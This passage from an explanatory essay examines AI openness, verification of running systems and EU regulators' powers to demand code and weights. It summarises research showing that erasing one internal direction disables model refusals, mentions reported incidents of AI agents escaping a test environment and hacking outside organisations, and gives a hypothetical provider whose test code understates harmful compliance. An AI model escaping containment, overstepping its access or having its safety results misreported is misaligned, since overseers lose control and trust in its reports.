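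A fourth option is the most attractive for a company that wants to avoid paperwork. The company could publish the weights under an open licence, with a description of the architecture and instructions for use, but withhold the training code and data. It would get the same exemption as in the third case, so Article 53(2) gives providers no reason to publish more.

### Must open-source AI include its training data?

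The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to release the training data, but they must disclose where the data came from, how they selected, labelled and filtered them, and where others can obtain any that are public or for sale.

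The OSI definition demands more than Article 53(2) on code and data. The fourth option above would qualify for the EU exemption but fail the OSI definition, because it includes neither the training code nor a description of the data. inno3 describes the EU's idea of open source as access to code, parameters and architecture, and calls it minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the data nor a practical way to replicate the model. Article 53(2) is weaker still, as it doesn't mention code. The OSI is also stricter than the Commission on permitted uses. It requires that people can use the system for any purpose without asking permission, while the Commission accepts some safety restrictions.

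Some free-software advocates objected that the OSI had asked for too little. Source code is the form of a program that a programmer would choose to edit. They argued that a model gets its behaviour from data, so withholding the data is like withholding part of the source. The OSI replied that developers often have no right to share their data, such as medical records, and that requiring them to release it would limit open-source AI to the few fields where data can be shared freely.

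The invented bank illustrates both positions. Its weight file B penalises people who move often, and a critic might ask whether frequent movers in the bank's records defaulted more. The bank can't publish its customers' loan histories, but it could publish data information stating that the records cover loans from certain years and leave out applicants it refused. Readers would learn that the sample might be skewed, but only someone with access to the records could calculate the default rate of frequent movers.

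### Is "open" a way to avoid scrutiny?

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, assessed more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, code, documentation, licences and access. They found that many systems marketed as open source were "open weight" at best. They accuse many providers of withholding information about data to evade scientific and legal scrutiny, a practice often called open-washing. Because openness has many parts and comes in degrees, they warn against letting a single feature, such as the licence, decide whether a model counts as open. This criticism applies to a law that exempts models based on a short list of criteria.

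Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) argue more broadly in *Open (For Business)* that even a fully open model does little to spread power when only a few companies have the computing power, data and labour needed to build a large one. Those companies can benefit from the unpaid work of outside developers, and they invoke openness when they lobby against regulation.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's survey is good evidence of what providers withhold but weaker evidence of their reasons. Copyright lawsuits give both open and closed developers a reason to say little about their data. Widder, West and Whittaker's argument is about market power, and it could be entirely right without implying that any particular open model is harder to inspect.

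Defenders of open weights reply that outsiders can test open models in ways that no closed provider offers to the public. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) recorded the internal activity of 13 open chat models during harmful and harmless requests, and found a pattern that consistently distinguished the two. Erasing this pattern made the models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Someone who can only type prompts into a closed model cannot do this experiment. Other researchers can also repeat it on the same weights, whereas the provider of a closed model may change the model at any time.

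The experiment also showed that anyone who downloads such a model can disable its refusals with few resources. That danger supports the Act's approach of keeping safety duties for the most capable open models.

The defenders have the better case on how a finished model behaves, but the critics have the better case on how it came to behave that way. If an open model answers 90% of the questions in a mathematics test correctly, anyone can download it and confirm the score. But the model may have memorised the answers if the questions were in its training data, and outsiders can't reliably rule that out without information about the data.

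### Do open developers disclose more?

The most systematic evidence comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a yearly assessment. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators for each company's main model. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources used to build the model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Publishing the weights earns one point, and publishing code that lets others train and run the model earns another.

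The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to report on their own practices. They collected public information on another six, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond with corrections or new disclosures, which raised their scores by about ten points on average. The index measures how much companies disclose, so a high score does not show that a model is safe.

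| Open weights | Score | Closed weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Anthropic | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Google | 41 |
| Meta | 31 | Amazon | 39 |
| Alibaba | 26 | OpenAI | 35 |
| | | Mistral | 18 |
| | | Midjourney | 14 |
| | | xAI | 14 |
| Mean | 50 | Mean | 35 |
| Median | 32 | Median | 37 |

The open developers' mean score is 15 points higher, and their lead is largest on data and computing power. But much of the gap comes from IBM, and without it the open mean falls to 39. The closed developers have the higher median, which is the score of the company in the middle of each group. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, concludes that openness "correlates with—but isn't sufficient for—transparency". Even the correlation is fragile, because the comparison covers only five open companies and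 eight closed ones.

A company's customers may affect its transparency score more than its release policy does. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask about training data and risks before they build on a model. One company, Writer, scored 72 without releasing its weights. Effort also matters, since the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the other six averaged 25.

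The average score for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a decline in transparency. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter. Still, some companies did stop disclosing information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it did not.

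Only IBM published code for training and running its model, so the other four open-weight models in the index would fail to meet the OSI definition for that reason alone. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, the same information that was missing in the mathematics example.

Two of the low scorers show how much the Act's presumption of transparency can differ from what developers disclose. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence and Alibaba released Qwen 3 under Apache 2.0, and both licences permit almost any use. Both models probably qualify for the exemption unless the Commission finds that they pose systemic risk, yet DeepSeek satisfied only about a third of the indicators and Alibaba about a quarter. Both companies disclosed the size of their training data but not its mix of languages or subjects.

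Both must still publish a training summary. Their deadline is August 2027 because their models were on the market before the rules applied. The summary covers training data, where disclosure is weakest. The 13 companies scored 15% on average on the five indicators about the properties of training data, and AI21 Labs, which had published its weights and came third overall, scored zero.

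## How can an outsider tell that the published version is the one running?

An expert's findings about published code or weights apply to a live service only if the operator runs the same code and weights. The invented bank could publish its scoring program with weight file A and process real applications with file B. X's release included old code that its feed no longer used. To rule out a mismatch, an outsider needs a chain of custody, meaning a checkable link between the version people examined and the version running. Engineers know how to build most of that chain, and Apple has done so for one large AI service, but the main providers of hosted language models have not.

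### A compiler that hides its own changes

Before most programs run, a compiler translates their source code into machine instructions, known as a binary. Thompson (1984) argued in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that this translation can add instructions that no reader of the source will find.

Ken Thompson, who co-wrote the Unix operating system, described a compiler that recognised the source code of the login program and added a secret way in while translating it. The login program's source looked clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the trick. Thompson therefore made the compiler recognise its own source too. *Ken Thompson's "cc hack"* recounts that the compiler put both changes back whenever it translated a new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete them from the source, and they would survive in every later version that people built with that compiler.

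Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Thompson added that the same attack could work at lower levels, down to the instructions built into a chip, where it would be harder to detect.

The argument shows that such an attack is possible, not that it is common. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a defence. A tester translates the compiler's source with a second compiler from unrelated developers, then uses the result to translate the same source again. If the original compiler is clean and its build is repeatable, the final version matches the original bit for bit. A hidden addition would make the two differ, unless the second compiler contained the same one.

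### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins to his machines were using a lot of processor time. A failed login that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) traced the delay to xz, a free compression package widely used on Linux systems. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained hidden code that interfered with how the login program checks a user's key.

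The xz project kept its source in a public repository but issued each release as a separate archive, from which Linux distributions built their copies. The line that started the attack was only in the archives. It unpacked malicious code from files that were also in the public repository but looked like test data. A reviewer who read every line of ordinary code in the repository would not have found that line or any obviously malicious code.

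The attack also activated only on certain Linux systems, and only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package, the two main formats for distributing Linux software. Freund thought this condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

Digital signatures gave no protection because they proved only who had issued the files. Larhzu (2024), the project's long-standing maintainer, stated that a second maintainer, known as Jia Tan, had created and signed the compromised archives, so the signatures were genuine. Comparing an archive with the repository would have exposed the extra line. But such archives routinely contain automatically generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious.

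### Checking a running program step by step

Suppose the bank wants to prove that it uses its published scoring program with weight file A. It starts by publishing the source, the weight file, the 20% limit and the exact versions of all the tools and libraries it used. At this point an outsider can only trust the bank's claim that the material is complete and in use.

The bank then makes its build reproducible. Two builds of the same source often differ slightly, because the tools insert the date or process files in a different order. Once the bank removes these differences, anyone with the same source and tools can produce the same package, bit for bit. An outsider still has to trust the tools, which is where Thompson's argument applies. They also need the right source, because two people who build from the same tampered archive will get the same tampered package.

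People compare packages by their hashes. A hash is a number that a standard formula computes from a file, and the common SHA-256 formula produces one with 256 binary digits. Changing the weight on home moves from 0.05 to 0.45 would produce a completely different hash, and the probability that two different files share a hash by chance is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The comparison would be unreliable if someone could construct two different files with the same hash, but nobody is known to have done so for SHA-256.

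Next, the bank records the hash in a public transparency log, where entries can be added but not deleted or changed without detection. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry is included. The log prevents the bank from running a special version for one applicant and later denying that it existed. But somebody has to read the entries. Outsiders also have to compare the final hashes they receive, because a dishonest log operator could show different logs to different people.

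The last step is remote attestation. When the bank's server starts, a protected part of its hardware hashes the software as it loads. It signs this hash, called a "measurement", together with a random number from the person checking, so the bank can't reuse an old answer. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a proposal for confidential testing of AI models, explains that the signature leads back to a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, so neither the cloud company nor the server's user can forge it. The proposal also requires reproducible builds from public source, which let anyone work out what the measurement should be.

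Attestation moves much of the trust from the bank to the chipmaker. It also depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail that could extract such keys from Intel and AMD systems, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a bank has if it owns its servers.

Even a perfect attestation covers only what the operator included in the measurement. If the bank measures the program but loads the weight file separately, the check succeeds whichever weight file is loaded. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) distinguishes identifying a program from establishing what it does. A user's device accepts a server if the signature on the measurement of its software is valid and that measurement is in the public log. Neither condition tests whether the software treats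 people fairly or keeps their data private. Later cases show that a system can run exactly as published and still behave differently from its description.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's AI features handle simple requests on the user's device and send harder ones to servers, which Apple calls Private Cloud Compute (PCC). The servers have to decrypt a request to answer it. In *Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2024, Apple promises that nobody else can see the user's data, including Apple's staff, and that the servers delete it after responding.

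Apple records the measurement of every production release in a public log. Before sending a request, the phone checks each server's attestation against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed release can read it, even if Apple has secretly loaded an unlisted version onto others. Users get this protection automatically, and according to *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), they can also review the transparency records on their own devices.

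Apple also promised to publish the binaries of every release for researchers within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if a relevant update came out. Phones may rely on a release for up to three months before outsiders can inspect it, but Apple can't swap in a harmless version afterwards because the release's measurement is already in the log.

According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, published in October 2024, researchers can run a slightly modified version of the server software on a Mac, change and debug it, and send requests to demonstration models. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws and up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run code that the attestation does not cover.

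Apple keeps most of the source code secret. It publishes selected components under a limited-use licence, including the code that creates and checks attestations and the code that filters logs leaving a server. Researchers have to study the rest as machine code, which takes longer, and they can't rebuild the complete software from source. X's users, by contrast, could read much of the feed's source but had no way to confirm that X was running it.

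*πCreds* (2026) points out that PCC's users must rely on Apple's own auditing of the unpublished source. It proposes that a language model running in protected hardware audit the secret code and issue a certificate linked to the code's hash. Users would then depend on the model's ability to spot faults, which is also imperfect.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* notes that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete data it has received. Keeping the promise to delete requests therefore depends on the server's software, so someone has to inspect that software even when the cryptography is strong.

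Settings are a possible gap. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, has a copy of the contents page of Apple's PCC security guide. The page lists settings and downloaded assets that manage a server's behaviour while it runs, and an appendix on the services that use them. Researchers can study how the software responds to these settings. But *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* warns that listing a program in the log does not automatically prove the privacy properties of the settings, assets or models it uses.

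On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google's servers. These use Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip, so Apple no longer controls all the hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who compromised only one would not succeed. Apple also said it does not rely solely on the chips' built-in isolation, which is a sensible precaution after TEE.fail.

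Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026) that Google and Apple built an open-source version of the underlying server software so that outsiders could inspect it. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes a systems architect who asked what would happen if a government ordered Google to do something that Apple would have fought in court. Only Apple can approve the software, which should make it harder for Google to comply secretly, but nobody outside the companies has seen that tested.

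The Google version was incomplete when Apple announced it. Protections would be "gradually ramping" up during a summer preview, with research access and an expanded guide to follow later in the year. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates a substantial revision of the guide's contents page to 7 July. The revised page covers features such as an agent that keeps limited information between requests, so researchers checking the promise of deletion now have more to examine than in 2024. Apple's security blog had no further post on PCC by mid-September.

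### Hosted models without a chain of custody

Most people use large language models through a company's website or its API, which other programs use to send requests. The company can change the weights, the system prompt or the safety filters at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a change silent if it materially affects what users see and the company does not publicly link it to a named version and a date.

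They examined nine companies that offer their own models and seven hosts that also serve other companies' models. Their scorecard for the nine providers has 29 questions on matters such as version names, change records, safety evaluations and permission to test. The mean score was 16.4 out of a possible 37, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere scored 22, but two questions about consumer chatbots did not apply to it, so it earned a slightly larger share of its available points than OpenAI.

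Providers did much better at publishing information than at linking it to the model in use:

| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates in the API | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of a fixed version that customers can select | 5 |
| A list of which fixed version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| The exact version that the provider evaluated | 1 |
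| A way to link the served model to its published evaluation | 0 |

OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives detailed safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI did not specify in the report which dated version it had tested, so a customer who selects a dated version can't tell whether the results apply to it.

Anthropic came closest to a complete link between the evaluated model and the one running. It reported running the evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released version, although some figures on dangerous abilities were the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Outsiders still could not verify that the API was serving the evaluated model with the same system prompt and filters. The version name in an API's response is not independent evidence, because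 the provider supplies it.

A provider can also replace a model while keeping its name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. Test results from the start of that period would describe a different model from the one running at the end.

A model's behavior can also depend on which company hosts it. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Together AI disclosed that it served the open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed numerical format, while Groq did not disclose its format for the same weights. Storing weights with fewer digits makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers, so a test result from one host may not hold on another.

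Abraham and Bucknall found one encouraging exception in Replicate, which identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash and return to the same deployment later. They take this as proof that fixed identification is practical, and it is good evidence of that. But an outsider who can't download the package and compute the hash independently still has to trust Replicate. Attestation would remove much of the need for that trust.

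One researcher assigned the scores, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The scorecard measures only what providers disclosed up to about May 2026, so a provider with perfect internal records could still score zero on a question. The finding that no provider offered a complete link is more reliable than small differences in rank, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

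### Contracts that restrict testing

Outsiders could partly make up for missing records by testing the models. But Cohere's terms prohibit using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly cover benchmarking. They therefore count six of the nine providers as restricting tests. Together AI, a host, also bans benchmarking.

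The six are not equally restrictive. An academic who wants to measure how often a model refuses harmful requests is clearly at risk under Cohere's wording, but could argue that a clause about competing products does not apply. The uncertainty may still deter researchers who depend on access. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports named benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

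Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. They also want providers to report changes to system prompts, filters and other components within a fixed period, because existing rules mostly concern the model itself. The European Commission's one-third guideline, for example, measures the computation used to modify a model, and rewriting a system prompt uses none.

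### Comparing a served model with a reference copy

If a model's weights are public, a tester can run a reference copy and compare its answers with those of a host that claims to serve the same model. Because language models generate text partly at random, the tester has to compare how often each answer occurs over many runs.

Suppose the reference copy answers "yes" to a question 50% of the time, and the host's altered version does so 40% of the time. The tester needs nearly 400 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the host sends only one request in ten to the altered version, the overall rate falls only from 50% to 49%, and the tester needs about 39,000 answers from each. A host that wants to save money without being caught can therefore send only some requests to the altered version.

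Practical tests do better by combining many prompts and comparing whole passages of text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) describes a test that used an average of ten answers per prompt. Its median detection rate was 77.4% across the alterations tried, such as compressed weights. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published weights. The test could not show whether a host had compressed the model, made a mistake or substituted something else.

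*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based on text alone are weak against subtle substitutions and against providers who adapt to avoid detection. A provider that recognises the test prompts could send only those to the genuine model.

Testers without a reference copy can look for changes over time. Some APIs report the probability the model gave to each word fragment it produced. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly request a single fragment and track its average probability. They detected changes as small as one step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. For APIs that return only text, their *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, so a small change in the weights can change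 which one it gives. This cut costs about 30-fold.

These methods make daily monitoring affordable, but frequent testing produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false-positive rate, run every day for a year on an unchanged model, would produce about 18 of them. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. More importantly, a match between today's model and yesterday's doesn't show whether either is the one the provider evaluated.

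### Proving which model produced an answer

With cryptographic proofs, users don't have to infer from statistics which model produced an answer. The provider commits to its weights, as the bank could for file A, and attaches to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produced it. In a sound proof system, the chance of passing off a false result is small enough to ignore.

Generating such a proof is slow because the provider has to prove every multiplication in the model. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that a proof for a model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes to generate. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, so almost all the work falls to the provider. The 2025 system zkGPT cut the time for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to under 25 seconds. Such delays would be acceptable for occasional spot checks, but not for every reply in a conversation.

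The proof also leaves out anything the provider hasn't committed to. A user who can't see the system prompt needs the provider to commit to it too, or the provider could change the prompt without invalidating any proof. The user also has to know that the committed weights are the ones somebody evaluated.

Protected hardware could supply that last connection with less computation. *Attestable Audit* (2026) runs the audit of secret source code inside protected hardware and links the results to a hash of that code. It does not use zero-knowledge proofs because they do not scale to the audits it covers. If the build is also attested, a user can trace the running program back to the audit. A model provider could do something similar by having an evaluator record the hashes of the weights, system prompt and filters it tested, and having the servers attest to the same hashes. This check would be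 much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but users would have to trust the chipmaker and whoever has physical access to the servers.

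## When can a regulator demand source code?

Most ways of linking published code to a running system need the operator's help. An operator with something to hide can refuse, but a regulator may be able to insist. Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities can demand the source code of a high-risk system only when other checks have proved insufficient. The European Commission can demand the code of a general-purpose model earlier, along with the weights and much of what the provider's own staff can see. Elsewhere the threshold varies, and some trade agreements bar governments from requiring code from foreign companies except in certain circumstances.

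### High-risk systems

Every EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU rules. For a bank's credit-scoring system, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The European Commission's text of Article 74 gives these authorities "full access" to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, as far as their tasks require. They can access these remotely, for example through an API.

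Article 74(13) makes source code harder to obtain. The authority must give reasons for its request and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, logging and human oversight.
- It has exhausted the tests and audits that the provider's data and documentation allow, or these have proved insufficient.

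The EU's general Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019 also lets authorities demand technical information, including access to software embedded in a product. It applies wherever the AI Act has no specific rule (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025, *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems*). A provider would probably argue that Article 74(13) is such a rule, and that an authority cannot use the general power to avoid its conditions.

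Neither paragraph of Article 74 mentions weights, which is odd, since weights usually affect a system's output more than its code does. Under Annex VII of the Act, the notified bodies that certify some systems before sale can examine a trained model and its parameters, also as a last resort. But providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, so no notified body is involved. A supervisor that wanted the bank's weight file would have to argue that the file counts as documentation, or rely on the 2019 regulation.

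### Investigating the bank

Suppose that in 2028, once the high-risk requirements postponed by the Omnibus apply, tenants complain that the hypothetical bank refuses people who move often. The supervisor first asks the software firm that supplied the scoring program for its documentation and test data. The firm's reports cover accuracy by age and sex, but nobody has tested the effect of moving home.

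The supervisor then submits invented applicants through an API. Each spends 30% of their income on debt, has missed one payment and has held a job for two years. They differ only in how often they have moved in five years. The bank is using weight file B, so the supervisor gets these answers:

| Home moves | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | Approve |
| 1 | 12% | Approve |
| 2 | 18% | Approve |
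| 3 | 25% | Refuse |
| 4 | 34% | Refuse |

The supervisor has confirmed the complaint with five queries. If the documentation gives the general formula, the supervisor can also estimate the weight. Reversing the formula gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so a risk of 8% corresponds to a z of about −2.44 and a risk of 34% to about −0.66. The difference is 1.78 over four moves, or roughly 0.44 per move, which is close to the true weight of 0.45. A request for the source code would now fail, because the supervisor already has its answer without it.

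Now suppose the bank's log shows a risk of 25% for one real applicant who had moved twice, but the API gives 18%. The documentation doesn't explain the difference. The scoring program gets the number of moves from another program, which counts them from the applicant's address history, and the API skips that step. The supervisor can now show that testing has proved insufficient and that it needs the counting program's code to assess accuracy. That code might count the applicant's first address as a move, which would add one move to everybody's total.

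A large language model would be much harder to investigate this way. Five queries were enough here because the model has four inputs and a known formula.

### General-purpose models

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the office's powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

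Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information obtained through formal requests under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model through an API or other technical means, "including source code".

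The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of this access. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may include source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and every level of access that the provider gives its employees. No rule requires the Commission to try everything else before asking for code.

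The Commission can also order the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. A provider that saw the test questions could train its model to pass the test, or work out which weakness the Commission suspected. The draft would have let the Commission order providers to "disable and remove" such logging, as Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports, but the final text keeps only "disable". Switching off logs can also make it harder for a company to find out who copied its files.

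In a hypothetical case, a provider has a model that is good at attacking computer systems and reports that it carries out only 2% of harmful requests. The scientific panel doubts this and alerts the AI Office, which holds a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its tests and safeguards. The Commission then adopts a decision that states what access it wants and by when.

Evaluators first send 1,000 harmful requests through the API, and the model carries out 20, as reported. With employee-level access, they switch off a separate filter that screens requests, and the figure rises to 300. The model itself carries out far more harmful requests than the report implied, which matters if anyone steals the weights and runs them without the filter. Finally, the evaluators read the source code of the provider's testing program and find that it stops each attempt after ten minutes and counts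 unfinished attempts as refusals. When they allow an hour, the model completes 450.

The code was useful here because the evaluators had a narrow question about how the provider got its number. From the code alone, without the tests, they would have learned about the time limit but not how much difference it made.

The Commission could then order the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. If it plans a fine, the provider has at least 21 days, up from 14 in the draft, to submit a written reply of no more than 50 pages. Refusing access or giving misleading answers to a request for information can also lead to a fine, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

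### Has the Commission used these powers?

The Commission has used its power to ask questions, but by early December 2026 it had not announced any decision under Article 92 demanding access to a model or to source code.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some providers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

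Incidents over the summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent binding requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in an interview carried by Inside IT that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received such requests (*EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

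The model's source code would probably be of little use in investigating incidents like these. An investigator would want the test environment's settings, the network connections it allowed, and the logs of what the agent did. The implementing regulation covers most of this under hosting infrastructure and employee-level access.

It is less certain that the Act covers the incidents at all. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin think this means the Commission has no authority over the tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the same doubt. The Commission can respond that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though neither company meant to test in those conditions. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could have full access to a released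 model but no access to the unreleased model that caused an incident.

Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September (Cornelißen), but nothing indicates that the Commission had to order that access.

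In an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several civil society groups urge the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, with fines and removal from the market. They object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, doubts that access will be enough, because providers still largely decide what counts as "safe" and when they have tested enough, and proposes a public classification of such choices. The ten-minute limit in the invented example was one such choice, and the evaluators found it only because they could read the testing program.

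### Inspecting a platform's algorithms

The Digital Services Act gives the Commission similar powers over the largest online platforms and search engines, such as X. Three of its articles matter here:

- Article 40 lets the Commission, or the national regulator where a platform is based, demand the data needed to check compliance. The platform must also explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms if they ask.
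- Article 69 allows inspections. Officials can enter a platform's offices, copy its records and require access to its algorithms and IT systems, with explanations from staff.
- Article 72 allows the Commission to order access to databases and algorithms in the course of monitoring, without an inspection. It can appoint outside experts to help.

None of the three mentions source code by name, though it is hard to see how a platform could give access to an algorithm while withholding all of its code. They also don't require the Commission to try its options in any particular order.

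The Commission used some of these powers on X in January 2025. It asked for internal documents about the feed and recent changes to it, ordered X to keep documents about future changes until the end of that year, and requested access to some of X's commercial APIs to study how posts spread. The code published in 2023 could not have replaced any of this because it didn't record what X had changed and why. In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation, into sexualised images made with Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). At the same time, it extended its older case on the feed to cover X's move to a Grok-based ranking system.

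Access under Article 72 would also let experts test, on X's own ranking model, whether the paid checkmark still raises a post's score.

The EU's three routes compare as follows:

| | AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Act, general-purpose models | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand access | National authorities | The Commission | Mainly the Commission |
| Source code | Last resort | If appropriate to the evaluation | Covered by "algorithms", not named |
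| Weights | Not named | Named | Not named |
| Running system | Remote testing | Hosting infrastructure, employee-level access | IT systems, databases |

### The fight over trading code

American financial regulators tried to get routine access to source code before any of these EU laws existed. In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US derivatives markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required firms that traded by algorithm to keep copies of their code and every change to it, and to make them available for inspection like ordinary business records. The CFTC would not have needed a subpoena, a formal demand that the recipient can contest in court.

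Supporters, including CFTC chairman Timothy Massad, argued that investigators had always been able to examine traders' records. When programs replaced human traders, they said, the code became the record of why a firm had placed an order. If an algorithm disrupted a market, the agency would need to find out how, and a firm that had not kept its code might be unable to show how.

Trading firms replied that source code differed from an invoice because it contained their future trading strategies. A rival who saw the code could copy those strategies or trade against them, and CFTC staff sometimes left to work for private firms. Critics also doubted that the government could protect the code, since hackers had recently stolen the records of more than 21 million people from the federal personnel office. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, objected above all to the lack of a subpoena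 requirement, which he considered a matter of due process.

The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016, by two votes to one. Under the revision, its staff would need either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand that the commissioners had to approve, to obtain source code. Giancarlo voted against it because a special call still bypassed the subpoena process. In June 2020 the agency withdrew the proposal and instead proposed general principles requiring exchanges to guard against disruption from electronic trading, though it can still subpoena code.

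The opponents had the better argument about investigations after a failure. By then the regulator has a specific reason to ask for the code, and a few weeks' delay does little harm as long as the firm has to preserve it. Routine access would mostly help a regulator find faults before they caused losses, but that requires staff who can read trading code, and the CFTC had few.
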